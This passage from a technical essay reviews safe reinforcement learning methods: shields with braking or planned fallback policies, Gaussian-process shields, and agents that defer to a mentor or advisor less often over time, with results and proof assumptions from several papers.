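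Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that has to move to the right while keeping a pole balanced on top. With the shield, the cart didn't get as far as it did under the learned policy alone, which was also safe in this test. But when Bastani ran the policies for 1,000 steps instead of the 200 used in training, the learned policy was almost never safe, while the shielded one always was.

In another run, Bastani removed the part of the fallback that steers a moving cart back to balance. The cart then barely moved, because the shield rejected every action that would have taken it outside a small region. In this setting, a better fallback lets more proposals through, since the cart can recover from more places. When proposals must satisfy a target theorem, a better fallback lets fewer through, because each proposal has to be at least as good as the fallback.

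### What the backup's actions cost

A typical backup for a vehicle is to brake, which is safe but can leave the vehicle stuck behind an obstacle it could have driven around. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting loss *recovery regret*. For a state *s* in which the backup acts, let V*(s) be the most long-term reward anyone could expect from there, and let Q*(s, b) be the most anyone could expect after first taking the backup's action *b*. The cost of that one action is

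V*(s) − Q*(s, b).

Recovery regret depends on both how often the fallback acts and how much worse its actions are than the best ones. It is the average of this shortfall over all the states the agent visits, with earlier states weighted more heavily and a shortfall of zero wherever the learned policy acts. If the fallback acts in a quarter of the weighted steps and falls short by 0.04 each time, the recovery regret is 0.01.

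To reduce it, Banerjee and colleagues replaced braking with a planned recovery. When the shield rejects an action, a program searches up to five steps ahead for the most rewarding route, using the learned policy's estimates of what will happen after that. It considers only routes from which braking would still work at every point, and the vehicle brakes if the search finds none.

The comparison of the two methods covered 13 simulated tasks and two types of vehicle, one that could accelerate in any direction and one with two separately driven wheels. In the five tasks where only the vehicle moved, neither shield had to act after training. In the other eight, the vehicle had to get past circling obstacles or through openings in rotating walls around the goal.

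| Task | Overrides per episode, braking | Overrides per episode, planning | Score, braking | Score, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, free vehicle | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One wall, free vehicle | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two walls, free vehicle | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick walls, free vehicle | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles, two-wheeled | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
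| One wall, two-wheeled | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two walls, two-wheeled | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two thick walls, two-wheeled | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The rows average 90 overrides per episode with braking and 21 with planning. That fits the 76% reduction Banerjee and colleagues report, although they also give averages of 124.1 and 24.7, which don't match their results for the separate tasks. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so on average the fallback acted on at least 18% of steps with braking and 4% with planning. With two thick walls and the free vehicle, the rate with braking was at least 48%, and most runs never got past the first wall.

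The number of overrides doesn't determine the score. Braking took over about 144 times per episode in both tasks with moving obstacles, but one vehicle scored −1.3 and the other 6.3.

A better suggester doesn't necessarily lower the fallback rate either. In many runs with braking as the fallback, overrides became more frequent during training because the learned policy headed more directly for the goal and the shield kept rejecting its actions. With planning as the fallback, overrides became rarer because the training data included the planned detours and a large penalty for each rejected action, so the policy learned to propose actions that would pass.

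Even the braking shield compared well with unshielded methods that use penalties or constraints to discourage unsafe actions during training. Three such methods scored below zero on all eight tasks. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the agents learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles because the penalties were so harsh.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited search, each planned action loses at most 2Bγ^n in reward. *n* is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, *B* is the largest error in the learned estimates at that point, and *γ* is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. If *γ* is 0.99, a common choice, γ^5 is still 0.95, so looking five steps ahead hardly tightens the bound, and most of the benefit must come from accurate estimates. In a test on the thick walls, looking one step ahead worked much worse than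 looking five, while looking nine ahead sped up learning but led to the same final performance.

### Shielding without an exact model

Both of these shields rely on an exact, deterministic model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) instead learns the model from experience. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state with a margin of error, which generally narrows as data accumulate. The shield accepts an action only if the whole margin would stay within safe limits while the backup recovers and would end inside the protected region. Each step is allowed a small chance of error, and these chances add up. If the limit is one in 10,000 per step, for example, the shield guarantees a 90% chance of staying safe over 1,000 steps.

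By the end of training, the method had no safety violations on any of the ten tasks, though it had some early on, before the model's margins were accurate. On seven tasks, it had or shared the highest average score among the methods that were always safe. The older shields had an exact model and no random disturbances, so they faced an easier problem.

The fallback rate reached 100% on one task, Hopper, in which a simulated robot with 11 state variables earns rewards for staying upright and for hopping forward. The shield overrode the learned policy at every step, and the robot scored exactly 1,000, the full reward for staying upright, with nothing for moving forward. Goodall attributes such results to weak backups and small protected regions, and says finding larger regions for complex robots is an open problem.

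The three shielded methods also scored lower than two methods without a shield on a task in which a cart had to reach a target speed while balancing a pole. The shielded methods scored between 31 and 65, while the other two scored 152 and 171, with safety probabilities of 98% and 81%. In principle, a shield need not reduce performance this much. Goodall cites a 2025 method by Edwin Hamel-De le Court, Francesco Belardinelli and Goodall that gives probabilistic guarantees without sacrificing optimality.

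### A safe action is not always an improvement

All of these shields check only for safety, so they allow any action from which the backup can still recover, even a useless one. A verifier that demanded proof of improvement, as a target theorem does, would also reject safe actions whose benefit is unproven, so it would probably have fallen back more often on the same tasks. But it might have accepted some actions that the shields rejected, if their expected benefits outweighed a small risk.

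With an exact model, a shield could check for some improvements by simulation. If the default were to brake permanently, the shield could compare the total reward from braking immediately with the total from taking the proposed step before braking. But the real backup brakes for one step and then lets the learned policy propose another action. The value of that default depends on everything the agent would do afterwards, so proving an improvement over it would be difficult for the same reason as in the Gödel machine. A safety check avoids this difficulty because it only has to show that the backup *could* take over.

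### Agents that need less help over time

In some theoretical models, an agent that hands difficult decisions to someone else does so less and less often. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. Like Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, the agent considers only its most likely world models. It takes just enough of them for their total probability to exceed a fraction *β*, such as 95%, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case value across those models.

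Before acting, the agent decides whether to defer to the mentor. It randomly picks one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would get in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. Suppose the mentor would get 0.8, the agent's worst case is 0.5, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The agent then has a 15% chance of deferring, because the random amount must be below 0.3. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero.

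Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero over time and that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's. As long as the mentor seems able to do much better than the agent, the agent keeps asking and sees what the mentor's actions lead to. World models that predict those results poorly lose probability, until all the models that the agent keeps give the same estimate of how well the mentor's policy works. The agent's worst-case value then catches up with the mentor's value, so the agent no longer has a reason to ask.

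The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the countably many possibilities the agent considers, and that actual rewards never fall below a fixed positive amount. The result sets no limit on how long the process takes, and the calculations are infeasible in general. In an online post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen adds that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting and would be less likely to outperform its mentor.

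Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes stronger assumptions and gets explicit rates. The main danger is a trap, a state that permanently destroys value. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 every time and the other reduces all future rewards to 0. An agent that doesn't know which is which can't find out safely by itself. Kosoy's agent can delegate any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. It presses a button itself only if, under every hypothesis it still takes seriously, the advisor might have pressed that button.

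The proof assumes finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. It also assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small probability *ε* of choosing an optimal action in every state. If the discount factor is *γ*, the agent's effective planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy bounds the number of delegations by a constant times the fourth root of that horizon. The bound on *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best possible policy, grows as the horizon to the power 3/4. If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on delegations only doubles and the bound on regret grows eightfold, so the bound on regret per step halves.

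These rates leave out large factors. Consider an example with 100 hypotheses, ten actions and an advisor who acts optimally at least 10% of the time. If the constant Kosoy leaves unspecified is 1, the worst-case regret bound becomes informative only for horizons of about 10^14 steps, or three million years at one step per second. The bound on regret averaged over the hypotheses becomes informative at about a million steps. The agent may do much better than either bound guarantees.

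A proof-demanding agent may have no advisor to learn from. A fallback such as "do nothing" avoids many traps, but it is rarely the optimal action, so it fails Kosoy's second condition for an advisor. The agent also learns nothing from watching it about what other actions would do.

The agents in these models also defer less over time because they can act on evidence that falls short of proof. Kosoy's agent discards improbable hypotheses, and Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores the least likely world models. A verifier that requires the target theorem to hold in every possible model can't discard any model. Cohen and Hutter guarantee only that their agent will match its mentor in the limit, whereas a suggester-verifier agent must be at least as good as its fallback from the first decision. More observations also don't help when the missing step is a long calculation or an unproved theorem about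 factoring.

Learning can also stop if the agent gives up on a source of proposals. Samani and Atkeson warn that a system that rarely uses a component with a poor record won't detect when the component improves, and they recommend still sending it some work.

If the target theorem is about expected utility and the axioms describe how to learn from observations, the fallback rate can fall in the same way. The weather station, for example, could justify using its telephone line once it had logged enough successful calls. If the fallback is to use only the radio, the log never grows, and the station could go on falling back forever. If the fallback also makes a test call each time, eight successes in a row are enough for a proof under the same axioms as before, and the station can start using the telephone.
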